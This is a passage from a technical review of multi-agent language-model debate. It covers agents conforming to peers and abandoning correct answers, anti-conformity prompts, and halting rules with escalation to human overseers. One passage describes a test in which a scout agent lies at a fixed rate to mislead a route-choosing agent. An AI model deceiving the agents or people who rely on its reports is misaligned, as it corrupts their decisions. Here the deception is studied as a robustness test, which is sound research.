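In a further control, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of one another's messages. The team scored 31.3%, compared with 48.3% under reflection and 20.7% in debate. Of the 27.6 points lost in debate, 17 were therefore lost even without relevant messages from peers, and the extra text itself seems to have made the model less accurate. An overseer who blamed peer pressure would choose the wrong remedy, and shorter messages might help more. All three models are small, and larger ones may handle long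 prompts better.

The way a prompt describes the agents' relationship can also change how disputes end. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description to the prompt, either positive or negative throughout, of how agents respond to one another's opinions and proposals. A team of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B then debated 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Among the questions on which their opening answers differed, the agents reached a wrong consensus on 11.2% with the negative description and 32.0% with the positive one.

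That comparison makes receptiveness look worse than it was, because correct consensus also rose, from about 23% to 45%. The receptive agents reached consensus much more often, and a little over half of the additional consensuses were correct. But consensus became a less reliable sign of accuracy, because the share that was correct fell from 67% to 58%. When two of the three agents opened with the same wrong answer, fewer than 5% of debates ended in correct agreement with either description.

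Developers can also leave out descriptions of agents' relationships. Across two teams, two benchmarks and three kinds of relationship, fully positive descriptions gave lower accuracy than no description in 10 of 12 comparisons. Telling agents that their relationships were neutral lowered accuracy in all 12.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* measures "disagreement collapse", the share of debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right and don't end with all agents agreeing on the right answer. In debates without a judge, the rate on MMLU-Pro was 55% to 63% with two agents and 27% to 37% with three. On common-sense questions it was 80% to 86% with two agents and 43% to 52% with three.

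The measure behind these figures combines debates in which the right agent gave in with debates in which nobody did. The difference matters because an overseer can still escalate a case in which the agents disagree, whereas a wrong consensus gives no sign of a problem. The lower rates for three agents don't show that larger groups protect dissenters, because the right answer can start with a majority among three agents but always starts level with a wrong one between two.

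### Telling conformity from persuasion

An overseer who sees an agent change its answer would like to know whether an argument convinced it or the others simply outnumbered it. Hao and colleagues separated the two by testing each agent under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' bare answers, and seeing their answers with full reasoning. In 487 cases, the agent seemed persuaded by the reasoning, because it kept its answer in the first two conditions but switched to another agent's answer in the third.

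Only 30% of their switches went from wrong to right. Another 34% went from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Switches after bare answers were corrections slightly more often (36%). The agents in the 487 cases had already resisted bare answers, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but these figures are no reason to assume that agents improve their answers when an argument changes their minds.

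Isolated agents were especially likely to give up a right answer after reading their peers' arguments. Hao and colleagues studied agents that had the right answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, although none of their four peers shared it. After seeing only their peers' answers, 68% switched to a peer's wrong answer, and 96% did after also reading the reasoning. When three peers shared the right answer, only about 6% switched in either condition. The first two figures rest on 98 cases from one older model, GPT-4o, but they concern the kind of dissenter an overseer would want to protect.

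Another experiment varied how a single peer presented a wrong answer. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general text that did nothing to solve the problem, or offered a plausible but mistaken argument. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
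| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are high partly because the experimenters chose questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of giving in. The differences between rows are more informative. Text that merely resembled reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek less likely, while on Qwen it had about the same effect as a bare assertion. The effect on GPT-4o was not robust, since in another version of the experiment such text added only two points to the effect of a bare answer.

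A developer can run the same test on its own agents by replacing a peer's argument with filler. If an agent switches just as readily, its concessions reveal little about the arguments. But passing the test doesn't make an agent's concessions trustworthy, because the plausible wrong argument was the most effective message for all three models. The test shows whether an agent responds to content, but a separate check is needed to establish whether that content is correct.

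In some studies, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether an agent reasoned independently. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, GPT-5-mini scored agents from 0 to 100 on how much they echoed others. Across the common-sense debates, higher scores went with abandoning right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). The score could help identify debates in which agents give way too easily, but the correlation covers only harmful changes, and an agent that echoes its peers will sometimes copy a right answer too.

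### Telling agents not to conform

If agents give way too easily, the obvious remedy is to tell them not to. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Free-MAD*, wrote a prompt that warns of malicious agents spreading wrong answers. It forbids an agent to adopt an answer because the majority supports it, requires it to name specific errors in the others' reasoning, and tells it to keep its own answer if it can't determine who is right. They combined this prompt with a new way of choosing the final answer, which scores every answer given during the debate instead of counting votes at the end. Testing each change separately gave these average accuracies:

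| Prompt | One round, vote | One round, score | Two rounds, vote | Two rounds, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| Anti-conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

With an ordinary vote, the prompt added 1.7 points after one round and subtracted 0.2 after two. On roughly 500 questions, neither change is distinguishable from chance. The scoring method accounts for most of the improvement.

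The method gives an answer 20 points for each agent that opens with it. In the first round of debate, an answer gains 10 points for each agent that keeps it and 15 for each agent that adopts it, and loses 12.5 for each agent that abandons it. Later rounds count for less. If two agents open with A and one with B, A starts with 40 points and B with 20. If one of the A agents then switches to B, B leads by 45 to 37.5. If the B agent switches to A instead, A leads by 75 to 7.5.

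The method thus treats every change of answer as evidence for the new answer, even when an agent gives in without a reason, so it depends on agents that don't conform. Some of its advantage may simply come from how the ordinary method handles ties. Most of the groups had four agents, so votes could tie, and the ordinary method then picks one of the tied answers arbitrarily.

Cui and colleagues warn that the prompt can make agents stubborn, particularly on easy tasks and with weaker models. An agent that has to find errors in its peers' reasoning may invent them. In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to decode a short message in which each letter had been shifted by three places. A peer correctly read it as "ENCRYPTED WORD". The agent with the anti-conformity prompt called this a mistake and said that both words decode to "ENCRYPTED", though it still chose the letter of the right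 option.

Hao and colleagues tried a more selective approach. They used only information available before the debate to predict which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave the top 20% a prompt encouraging independence. Among those agents, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of switching, the same kind of prompt cut switches from right to wrong by 13.6 points. But an overseer who had the answer key wouldn't need a debate, and the information available beforehand predicted which agents would switch much better than it predicted whether a switch would be harmful.

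Mixing stubborn and agreeable agents gives small gains at best. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* used prompts to set each agent at one of eight levels between stubborn and agreeable. Pairs of agreeable agents usually did worst, and the best pairs often combined the two temperaments. But on common-sense questions, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% across all combinations, below the 85.5% of a single Qwen agent. When Qwen debated Llama, two stubborn agents did best, at 82.1%.

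Mansuri and colleagues got better results with their honesty instruction, which encourages agents to report a disagreement, whereas the anti-conformity prompt tells them to resist being persuaded. They also tested it on tasks in which a dissenter often has facts that the others need. When agents lack such facts, making them hold out longer protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

Anthropic describes the underlying difficulty as a balance between trust and scepticism, in which simply increasing either one to prevent some failures makes others worse. An agent that readily believes a lone dissenter is also easier for a liar to mislead. In a companion test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to about 62% with Anthropic's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Mythos 5, the model whose groups did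 best on the hidden-profile task. Heeding lone dissenters and resisting liars may therefore not conflict for a capable enough model, because it can compare the reports with one another instead of trusting or doubting them all.

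## Tests of halting rules that read answers and arguments

Most halting rules use the answers, stated probabilities, arguments, or program-checkable results that a debate produces as it runs. These rules have no stated error rate, unlike sequential tests and conformal sets (sets of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate).

### Round limits, judges and agreement

The oldest rule stops a debate after a fixed number of rounds, and developers still use it. In *L-MAD* (2026), which tests debate on legal questions, agents either talk until enough of them agree or talk for a fixed number of rounds, such as three, and then vote.

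Liang and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue opposite sides before a judge. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) includes a prompt for such a judge. After each round, the judge must state whether one answer is clearly preferable, and if so, the debate ends with that answer. The prompt tells the judge to decide only once it is certain and recommends waiting for at least two exchanges.

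Hu and colleagues tested the set-up of Liang and colleagues on five benchmarks with Gemini-2.0-Flash. The set-up was 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote on every benchmark. Hu and colleagues suspect that hearing both sides equally makes the wrong side too likely to persuade the judge. The comparison covers the whole set-up, so it doesn't show whether the judge ended debates at the wrong time.

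A system can also check for agreement before any debate begins. In *ARMOR-MAD*, Niu and Zhang (2026) asked three different models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus) for separate answers and skipped the debate if the answers agreed. Otherwise the models debated until all three agreed, for at most three rounds. The table compares this system with a fixed-length debate among the same models, using 200 questions from each benchmark.

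| Benchmark | Debates skipped | Accuracy when skipped | Accuracy when debated | Overall accuracy | Fixed-length debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics | 17.0% | 91.2% | 60.2% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 89.5% | 99.4% | 71.4% | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | 75.0% | 95.3% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.5% | 96.3% | 71.4% | 81.5% | 76.0% |

Niu and Zhang set the threshold for skipping a debate at 0.67, which they describe as two of three agents agreeing. But two thirds is slightly less than 0.67, and the results suggest that the system required all three to agree. If two had been enough, only questions that drew three different answers would have gone to debate. Models this accurate should rarely give three different answers on MMLU, yet a quarter of the questions were debated.

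Agreement among different models was a good reason to skip debate. Across the four benchmarks, the system skipped 444 debates and got only 14 of those questions wrong. The rule's drawback is that no agent challenged those 14 answers, which include 7 of the system's 20 errors on MMLU. Debate seems to have been worthwhile when the models disagreed on hard mathematics. A vote on the opening answers got 50.5% of all the problems right, 15 points less than the full system.

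The gain over fixed-length debate is harder to credit to the halting rule, because the full system also chooses its final answers differently. When Niu and Zhang removed the required answer format on grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.5%, almost the same as that of fixed-length debate. A program that can't recognise two differently written numbers as equal treats them as a disagreement and starts an unnecessary debate. On hard mathematics, where most questions went to debate anyway, the system used only 10% fewer tokens.

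When choosing the final answer, it also gives no weight to an answer whose text differs too much from the others. Niu and Zhang acknowledge that this can silence a lone expert.

### Counting repeated answers

Agents that never agree need another way to stop. HCP-MAD, the system that Liu and colleagues designed, counts how often two agents repeat or swap their answers. The agents run on different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, and debate only if their opening answers differ. Write $y_{1,t}$ and $y_{2,t}$ for their answers after round $t$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The exchange counter $E_t$ and the deadlock counter $D_t$ are

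$$e_t=\mathbb{1}[y_{1,t}=y_{2,t-1}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[y_{2,t}=y_{1,t-1}],\qquad E_t=(E_{t-1}+1)\,e_t,$$

$$d_t=\mathbb{1}[y_{1,t}=y_{1,t-1}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[y_{2,t}=y_{2,t-1}],\qquad D_t=(D_{t-1}+1)\,d_t.$$

$e_t$ is 1 when the agents have swapped answers, and $d_t$ is 1 when both have kept theirs. Each counter grows while its pattern continues and returns to zero when the pattern breaks. The debate ends when the agents agree, when either counter reaches 2, or after round 3. The last column of the table comes from one of Liu and colleagues' published debates, about which stars two astronomical instruments can detect.

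| | Repeated answers | Swapped answers | Wandering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | AB | AB | BD |
| Round 1 | AB: $D=1$, $E=0$ | BA: $D=0$, $E=1$ | DB: $D=0$, $E=1$ |
| Round 2 | AB: $D=2$, stop | AB: $E=2$, stop | AD: $D=0$, $E=0$ |
| Round 3 | | | CB: $D=0$, $E=0$, limit reached |

In the wandering debate, the correct answer was D. Each agent gave it at some point, but they never gave it at the same time, and by round 3 neither did. The counters didn't detect this because the agents broke the pattern after a single swap. Another published example doesn't fit the formulas. Liu and colleagues present it as answer exchange, but the agents swap once and then repeat themselves, so the exchange counter is 0 and the deadlock counter is 1.

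When a debate ends without agreement, the system brings in five fresh agents. Two of them answer the question without seeing the debate, and the other three review a summary of its last round. Each agent has one vote. If the two independent agents agree with each other, each gets an extra third of a vote, which lets them outvote two reviewers but not three. In the stars example, one independent agent and all three reviewers chose D, so the system recovered an answer that the debaters had lost.

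The next table gives accuracy on six benchmarks. The two baselines are an earlier debate method that used the same two models and a vote over three answers from Qwen alone.

| Benchmark | Three-answer vote | Earlier debate method | HCP-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.6% | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.2% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| GPQA | 41.9% | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| MATH-500 | 79.8% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
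| GSM8K | 94.2% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| AQuA | 85.0% | 83.9% | 88.6% |
| Average | 78.1% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Tokens per question | 1,376 | 3,168 | 2,137 |

HCP-MAD averaged 87.1% with a stronger pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash. A vote over three answers from GPT-4.1-mini alone reached 85.3% using about two thirds as many tokens. Most of the difference came from GPQA.

The counters can't have contributed much to these results. On MMLU, the two agents agreed from the start on 80% of questions, and debate settled another 14%. The remaining 6% went to fresh agents, so the counters ended debate on at most 6% of questions. They also saved at most one round per debate, because a counter can't reach 2 before round 2 and the limit is round 3.

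Liu and colleagues tested the system without "adaptive stopping". On MMLU, token use rose from 1,977 to 2,753 per question and accuracy fell by 0.3 points, or about four questions out of 1,474. On GPQA, token use rose from 3,724 to 4,180 per question and accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or five questions out of 198.

This test almost certainly removed more than the counters. To produce the whole saving on MMLU, the counters would have had to save nearly 14,000 tokens on every question that went to fresh agents, when the full process used fewer than 7,000 on such a question. Liu and colleagues define adaptive stopping to also include ending the debate at consensus, which probably explains most of the saving.

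The evidence is better for keeping the debate short and bringing in fresh agents. Raising the limit from two rounds to six barely changed accuracy on MMLU but lowered it on GPQA from 55.1% to 50.0%, or ten fewer correct answers. Removing the fresh agents reduced the number of correct answers by about 15 on MMLU and five on GPQA. Having five agents debate the unresolved cases instead of voting used more tokens on both benchmarks and gave no clear gain.

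### New arguments behind old answers

The deadlock counter tracks only the agents' answers. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a man has three pen pals who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes to write a page. One agent said he spends six hours a week writing, and the other correctly said three. Neither changed its answer in two rounds, so the counter reached 2 and the system called in new agents, who chose three hours.

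If the second agent had merely restated its sum in round 1, and had pointed out only in round 2 that the first agent had counted every letter twice, the counter would still have read 2. The debate would have ended before the first agent could read the objection, and an overseer would have classed the dispute as a deadlock just when one more round was most likely to resolve it.

Escalation limits the damage in HCP-MAD because the reviewers' summary includes the arguments from the last round. But the two independent agents never see the objection, and a system that only took a vote after the counter stopped the debate could lose the objection altogether.

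The system's prompt also makes persistent disagreement more likely. It instructs agents to keep their answers unless they find a specific error in their own reasoning, and to be especially careful about changing an answer they have held for two rounds. An unchanged answer therefore partly reflects the instructions. An overseer who uses these counters should at least check whether the latest messages contain an unanswered objection.

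### Waiting for accuracy to settle

Hu and colleagues' halting rule doesn't depend on their theorem that debate beats voting. It stops when the distribution of correct answers across many questions has nearly stopped changing. Seven agents judge each question in a batch, and after each round a program counts how many are right. The count $S_t$ for a question lies between 0 and 7. The rule fits the counts to a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

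$$S_t\sim w_t\,\mathrm{BB}(7,\alpha_1^t,\beta_1^t)+(1-w_t)\,\mathrm{BB}(7,\alpha_2^t,\beta_2^t).$$

A Beta-Binomial distribution describes counts whose underlying success rate varies. Here, each question has its own chance that an agent judges it correctly, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how those chances are spread. With two components, the model can describe a batch in which nearly all the agents get some questions right and nearly all get others wrong. The weight $w_t$ is the first component's share of the mixture.

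The program then compares the fitted distribution of success rates with the one from the round before, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If the fitted distribution puts 40% of questions below a success rate of one half after one round and 37% after the next, the gap at that point is 0.03. The rule stops all the debates when the statistic stays below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. The second round matters because a distribution can settle briefly and then move again, as it did with Gemini on one benchmark that combined images and text.

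In 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule stopped the debate after two to eight of a possible ten rounds, about five on average. Accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than after the full ten rounds. The largest loss was 1.03 points, and accuracy did not improve in any combination.

The statistical test probably saves fewer than five rounds in ten, because individual debates in this system also end as soon as the agents are unanimous. On JudgeBench, where the agents choose the better of two answers, the counts had clustered at 0 and 7 by round 2, so many groups already agreed and didn't need the test to stop.

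A fixed limit of three rounds did nearly as well as the adaptive rule. With Gemini, the adaptive rule used four to eight rounds and gained at most 0.6 points over the fixed limit, well within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues write that their rule used fewer rounds in this comparison, but by their own figures it used more on every benchmark.

The rule also can't stop a single live debate. Counting correct agents requires the right answers, and one question gives only one count per round, too few to estimate five parameters. A developer could instead apply the rule to a batch of past questions with known answers and use the result as a fixed limit on rounds for similar new questions. Even then, the distribution can stay stable while corrections and new errors cancel out.

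*SMADE-IE* (2026) applies the idea of stability to individual cases without an answer key. Its agents debate how to label pieces of text, and the system keeps a probability for each candidate label. It stops when one label is clearly ahead or when the probabilities have almost stopped changing. The second condition is meant for labels so similar that neither may ever get clearly ahead. But the system also gives less and less weight to arguments that other agents have repeatedly weakened, which makes later updates smaller. The probabilities may therefore settle partly because of this discounting, not just because the agents have run out of evidence. The test in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also works on a live debate, but it depends on a judge that can already recognise a good consensus.

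### Probabilities and evidence

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, built a halting rule that reads more than the agents' chosen answers. Two agents discuss a medical case, give a probability for each possible diagnosis and cite evidence. The system measures their disagreement $D$ on a scale from 0, when their probabilities are identical, to 1, when they have no diagnosis in common. It then calculates how much of the remaining disagreement the latest round removed. Leaving out some averaging over recent rounds, this is

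$$r_t=\frac{D_{t-1}-D_t}{D_{t-1}},$$

or zero if disagreement rose. A similar ratio tracks how much more certain the agents' combined forecast has become. The debate stops when both ratios have stayed low for a set number of rounds and the cited evidence is relevant enough. Such a rule can detect progress that an answer counter would miss, for example when an agent keeps its favourite diagnosis but becomes much less sure of it.

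In one published case, the patient had dengue fever. After the first round, GPT-4o gave dengue a probability of 60%, while Gemini preferred a general "viral infection". Disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and the system stopped with the correct diagnosis. Chang and Chang describe this as a plateau, but by the formula, the second round removed 34% of the disagreement and the third removed 95% of the rest. The debate seems to have stopped because the agents nearly agreed, and consensus stopping would have worked just as well.

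The agents' instructions also changed during the debate, from challenging each other aggressively in the first round to building on points of agreement by the third. This change may have caused part of the fall in disagreement. An agent could drop a correct objection to follow the new instructions, and the halting rule would count its silence as convergence.

The system named the right disease first in 77.8% of 1,500 medical cases, using an average of 2.7 rounds and 18,400 tokens. A debate in the style of Liang and colleagues reached 74.1% with 3.3 rounds and 22,600 tokens. Chang and Chang removed the changing instructions, the evidence filter and the weighting of agents one at a time, and accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points each time. They did not remove the halting rule by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

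When the system stops, it also lists the information that would reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is useful to an overseer. For the dengue patient, it proposed asking about travel and ordering specific blood tests. If two agents disagree because neither has the decisive fact, fetching that fact is a better use of money than another round of argument.

### Entropy and novelty

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a set of answers after a program groups those with the same meaning. *Adaptive Termination for Multi-round Parallel Reasoning* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used it to stop a process that resembles debate among copies, in which one model writes several answers in parallel, reads them all and answers again. The program groups only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them, so a new argument for an old answer doesn't change the entropy.

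Xu and colleagues tried two versions of the rule. The first stops when entropy falls below a threshold taken from practice mathematics questions, and the second stops at the first round with lower entropy than the opening round. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, the second version raised the accuracy of a randomly chosen answer from 52.9% to 66.3% with a 32-billion-parameter model and eight parallel answers. But a simple vote among the baseline answers reached 65.8%, and a vote after adaptive stopping reached 69.2%, so adaptive stopping improved the vote by about one problem.

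More than 70% of runs stopped at the second round, the earliest this version allows. The rule therefore acted much like a fixed two-round limit, but Xu and colleagues' results tables do not compare it with one.

They also found a case that shows why an overseer shouldn't wait for entropy to reach its minimum. A smaller model began with one correct answer out of eight and reached three in round 2, its best round. By round 7, entropy had fallen from 63 to almost zero, and all eight answers were wrong. The model had stopped writing out detailed reasoning and just repeated a short answer. The adaptive rule stopped at round 2, but it did so because entropy had begun to fall, not because accuracy had peaked.

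Across questions, accuracy fell from 97% to 19% as entropy rose, so entropy helps find the questions a model is likely to get wrong. This doesn't show that another round will help with them.

A different approach is to stop when the agents add nothing new. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used a program that measures differences in meaning to compare about 61,000 second-round arguments with what the agents had read or written in the first round. The median novelty was 0.068, where 0 means no new content, and only 5% of arguments scored above 0.347. More than half of the arguments would fail a rule that required a score of 0.1 to continue.

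Low novelty is weak evidence that an argument is useless. For example, "You counted every letter twice" contains little new information but could settle the pen-pal dispute. High novelty is also weak evidence of progress. In a sample of 3,000 arguments, those with more new information were slightly less likely to be correct, with a correlation of about −0.2. *More Debate, Same Evidence* suggests that agents produce more new material on hard questions, where they also make more mistakes.

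Cruder measures go wrong more easily. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) measures argument diversity by the share of words that two texts don't have in common, ignoring words shorter than three letters. By this measure, "The tumour is benign" and "The tumour is not benign" differ by only 0.25, while "The tumour is benign" and "The growth is harmless" differ by 0.8. A halting rule based on it would treat the contradiction as near-repetition and the paraphrase as a new argument. The paper warns that greater diversity does not necessarily mean better performance.

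### Checks from outside the debate

A program that tests the agents' work can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how they argue. Agora-Opt, the system in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, does this for optimisation problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost. Each team of agents turns a written problem into equations and code, then runs a solver, a program that calculates the best solution. The debate ends before its round limit only if the teams' solver results match.

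Suppose a bakery can make up to 100 items a day, earns $3 on each loaf and $5 on each cake, and must make at least 20 loaves. One team includes the loaf minimum and calculates a profit of $460. The other forgets it and gets $500. The profits differ whatever the teams say about their methods, so the debate continues. The agents can't end it by politely agreeing, because the results won't match until one team changes its equations.

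But the solver checks only the equations it receives. If both teams forget the loaves, both get $500, and the system stops with a wrong consensus that looks well verified. If the teams get different results, the overseer can't use the solver to decide which is right, since each is the correct solution to a different set of equations. A stronger check would test the proposed plan against the original requirements. A program could then reject the plan with no loaves even if every agent supported it.

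*From Soliloquy to Agora* reports that debate sometimes produced correct equations even when every team had started with flawed ones. A judge who could only choose among the opening solutions would have failed in those cases. The system also stores how the teams resolved earlier disagreements, including which checks mattered and which corrections led to agreement. An overseer could use this record to estimate how likely a similar dispute is to end well.

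The table shows where each rule is most likely to fail.

| Halting rule | What it reads | What it misses | Halting error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed round limit | The number of rounds | Everything the agents write | Too late on easy questions, too early on hard ones |
| Agreement, before or during debate | Whether the answers match | Mistakes that all the agents share | Too early, with a wrong consensus |
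| Judge asked whether to end | The answers and arguments | Errors behind its own confidence | Too early if overconfident, too late if hesitant |
| Exchange and deadlock counters | Two agents' recent answers | New arguments for unchanged answers, and answers that wander | Too early for a dissenter with a new argument, too late for wandering agents |
| Stable distribution of correct answers | Correct counts across a labelled batch | The state of any single debate, and changes that cancel out | Too late for settled questions, too early for those still improving |
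| Plateau in probabilities and evidence | Stated probabilities and cited evidence | Whether agents converged because of their instructions | Too early if a dissenter has given way |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of final answers | The arguments, and whether a shared answer is right | Too early after a wrong consensus, too late if it waits for the minimum |
| Novelty of arguments | Changes in wording or meaning | Whether the new content is correct or relevant | Too early for a brief correction, too late for new but useless text |
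| Matching solver results | The calculated results | Requirements that every team misread | Too early when the teams share a mistake |

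## Tests of halting rules with error rates and human escalation

Two statistical methods let the overseer choose an error rate in advance, which a counter of repeated answers does not. A sequential test limits how often the evidence leads to the wrong conclusion about a debate. Conformal prediction limits how often a set of candidate answers omits the correct one. If the set contains more than one answer, the system hands the case to a person. Both methods need a calibration set of past debates with known outcomes.

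### Wald's sequential test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose between two explanations when every observation costs money. His test checks after each observation whether the evidence is strong enough and stops as soon as it is, whereas the usual method fixes the number of observations beforehand.

Suppose an overseer asks reviewers, one at a time, whether an answer is correct. Each reviewer works independently and says yes 70% of the time if the answer is correct and 30% of the time if it is wrong. A yes is therefore 7/3 times as likely if the answer is correct, and a no is 7/3 times as likely if it is wrong. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the overseer continues until the replies are at least 19 times (0.95 divided by 0.05) as likely in one case as in the other. A lead of three replies gives a ratio of 12.7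 and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the overseer stops when either yes or no leads by four.

This takes 9.3 reviewers on average and gives the wrong verdict 3.3% of the time. A fixed panel that decided by majority would need 19 reviewers to be as accurate. More generally, the test needs roughly half as many observations as the best fixed-size test when both error rates are 3% or less, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*. Wald also proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. These results assume that the observations are independent and that the overseer knows in advance how likely each observation is under each explanation.

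### A judge's score as evidence

Andrea Morandi applied the test to debates in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. After each round, a language model acting as judge gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' positions agree. One explanation of the scores is that the agents have converged, and the other is that they have not. Each explanation has its own curve, $f_1$ or $f_0$, showing how likely each score is. The rule adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

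$$\Lambda_R=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

Here $s_r$ is the score in round $r$. With error rates of 5%, the debate ends with a verdict of consensus when the total reaches log 19 (about 2.94) and with a verdict of no consensus when it falls to −2.94. Otherwise, it ends after eight rounds.

The curves are Beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. In Morandi's worked example, $f_1$ is Beta(6, 3), with an average score of 0.67, and $f_0$ is Beta(3.5, 6), with an average of 0.37. A score of $s$ then adds

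$$-0.577+2.5\log s-3\log(1-s)$$

to the total. A score of about 0.52 adds nothing.

| Judge's scores | Added per round | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +4.71 | 4.71 | Stops at once: consensus |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | −3.93 | Stops at once: no consensus |
| 0.60 every round | +0.89 | 0.89, 1.79, 2.68, 3.58 | Stops after four rounds: consensus |

In a simulation that drew scores from these two curves, the rule took 2.4 rounds on average and identified the right curve 98% of the time. But Morandi had chosen the curves to produce roughly the intended number of rounds, so the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real judges' scores follow such curves.

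### What happened with real debates

Morandi then ran debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 also judging. The table compares the sequential rule with a fixed five rounds and with a simple vote, on 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, vote | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
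| GSM8K, five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K, sequential rule | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU, vote | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU, five fixed rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU, sequential rule | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

Morandi appears to count the opening answers as the first round, judging by the number of calls. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, the rule therefore ended 98% of debates before the agents had seen one another's answers, and it used about a quarter as many calls as five fixed rounds. On MMLU, it ran to the eight-round cap on 99.5% of questions and cost 2.1 times as much as five fixed rounds.

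All the differences in accuracy on both benchmarks could be due to chance. The vote matched five rounds of debate at a fifth of the cost, so there was almost no productive disagreement on these questions for a halting rule to detect. The experiment can therefore test whether the rule saves money, but not whether it can identify debates worth continuing.

The rule failed on MMLU because the judge's score did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For these experiments, Morandi fitted new curves to 40 separate questions per benchmark and sorted the debates by whether the final answer was correct instead of by whether the agents agreed. On GSM8K, the fitted curves had average scores of 0.85 for correct debates and 0.38 for incorrect ones. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95. The judge was scoring agreement, and agents that choose among four letters agree closely whether the letter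 is right or wrong.

A perfect score of 1.00 adds about 267 to the total on GSM8K but only about 0.07 on MMLU, according to the fitted curves. Eight perfect scores on MMLU would add about 0.6, far short of 2.94. The overseer could have worked this out from the curves before running any live debates, and Morandi presents this kind of check as the method's main practical benefit. When the curves are this close together, the overseer should find a better signal or skip the debate, because running the rule is worse than having no rule.

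The calibration sets also contained very few incorrect debates. If the models are right 94% of the time, 40 questions yield only two or three incorrect debates, and if they are right 99% of the time, probably one at most. The curve for incorrect debates on GSM8K may therefore describe one or two unusual questions. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates for practical use, but the number of incorrect debates matters more than the total. To get 30 incorrect debates from agents that are right 94% of the time, an overseer would need about 500 questions with known answers.

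### Ending a debate because the agents disagree

Under Morandi's definition, "not converged" also means that "one more round is justified". Yet the rule ends the debate when it accepts "not converged", and allows another round only while the evidence is unclear. Agents whose opening answers scored 0.20 would never get to discuss them, although by the definition they should.

The rule's no-consensus verdict makes more sense as a trigger for escalation. Morandi suggests sending such cases to a stronger model, a human reviewer or a larger group of agents. A prototype writes a report for whoever takes over, listing the smallest claim in dispute, which agents took each side, what information might settle it, and where to send the case. But a low score shows only that the agents disagree at that point, and more debate can often resolve the disagreement.

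In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The agents' opening answers differed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions. After three rounds, the agents agreed on the correct answer to at least 1,356 of those. On engineering questions, the majority's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 77.9% in the first round and reached 80.0% after the third. Escalating every initial disagreement would have sent people many cases that the agents could settle themselves.

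A test that matched the overseer's decision would compare the hypothesis that another round would improve the answer with the hypothesis that it would not. Its calibration set would need debates that ran to the end, so that the overseer could see what happened after each low score.

### From a set of answers to a decision

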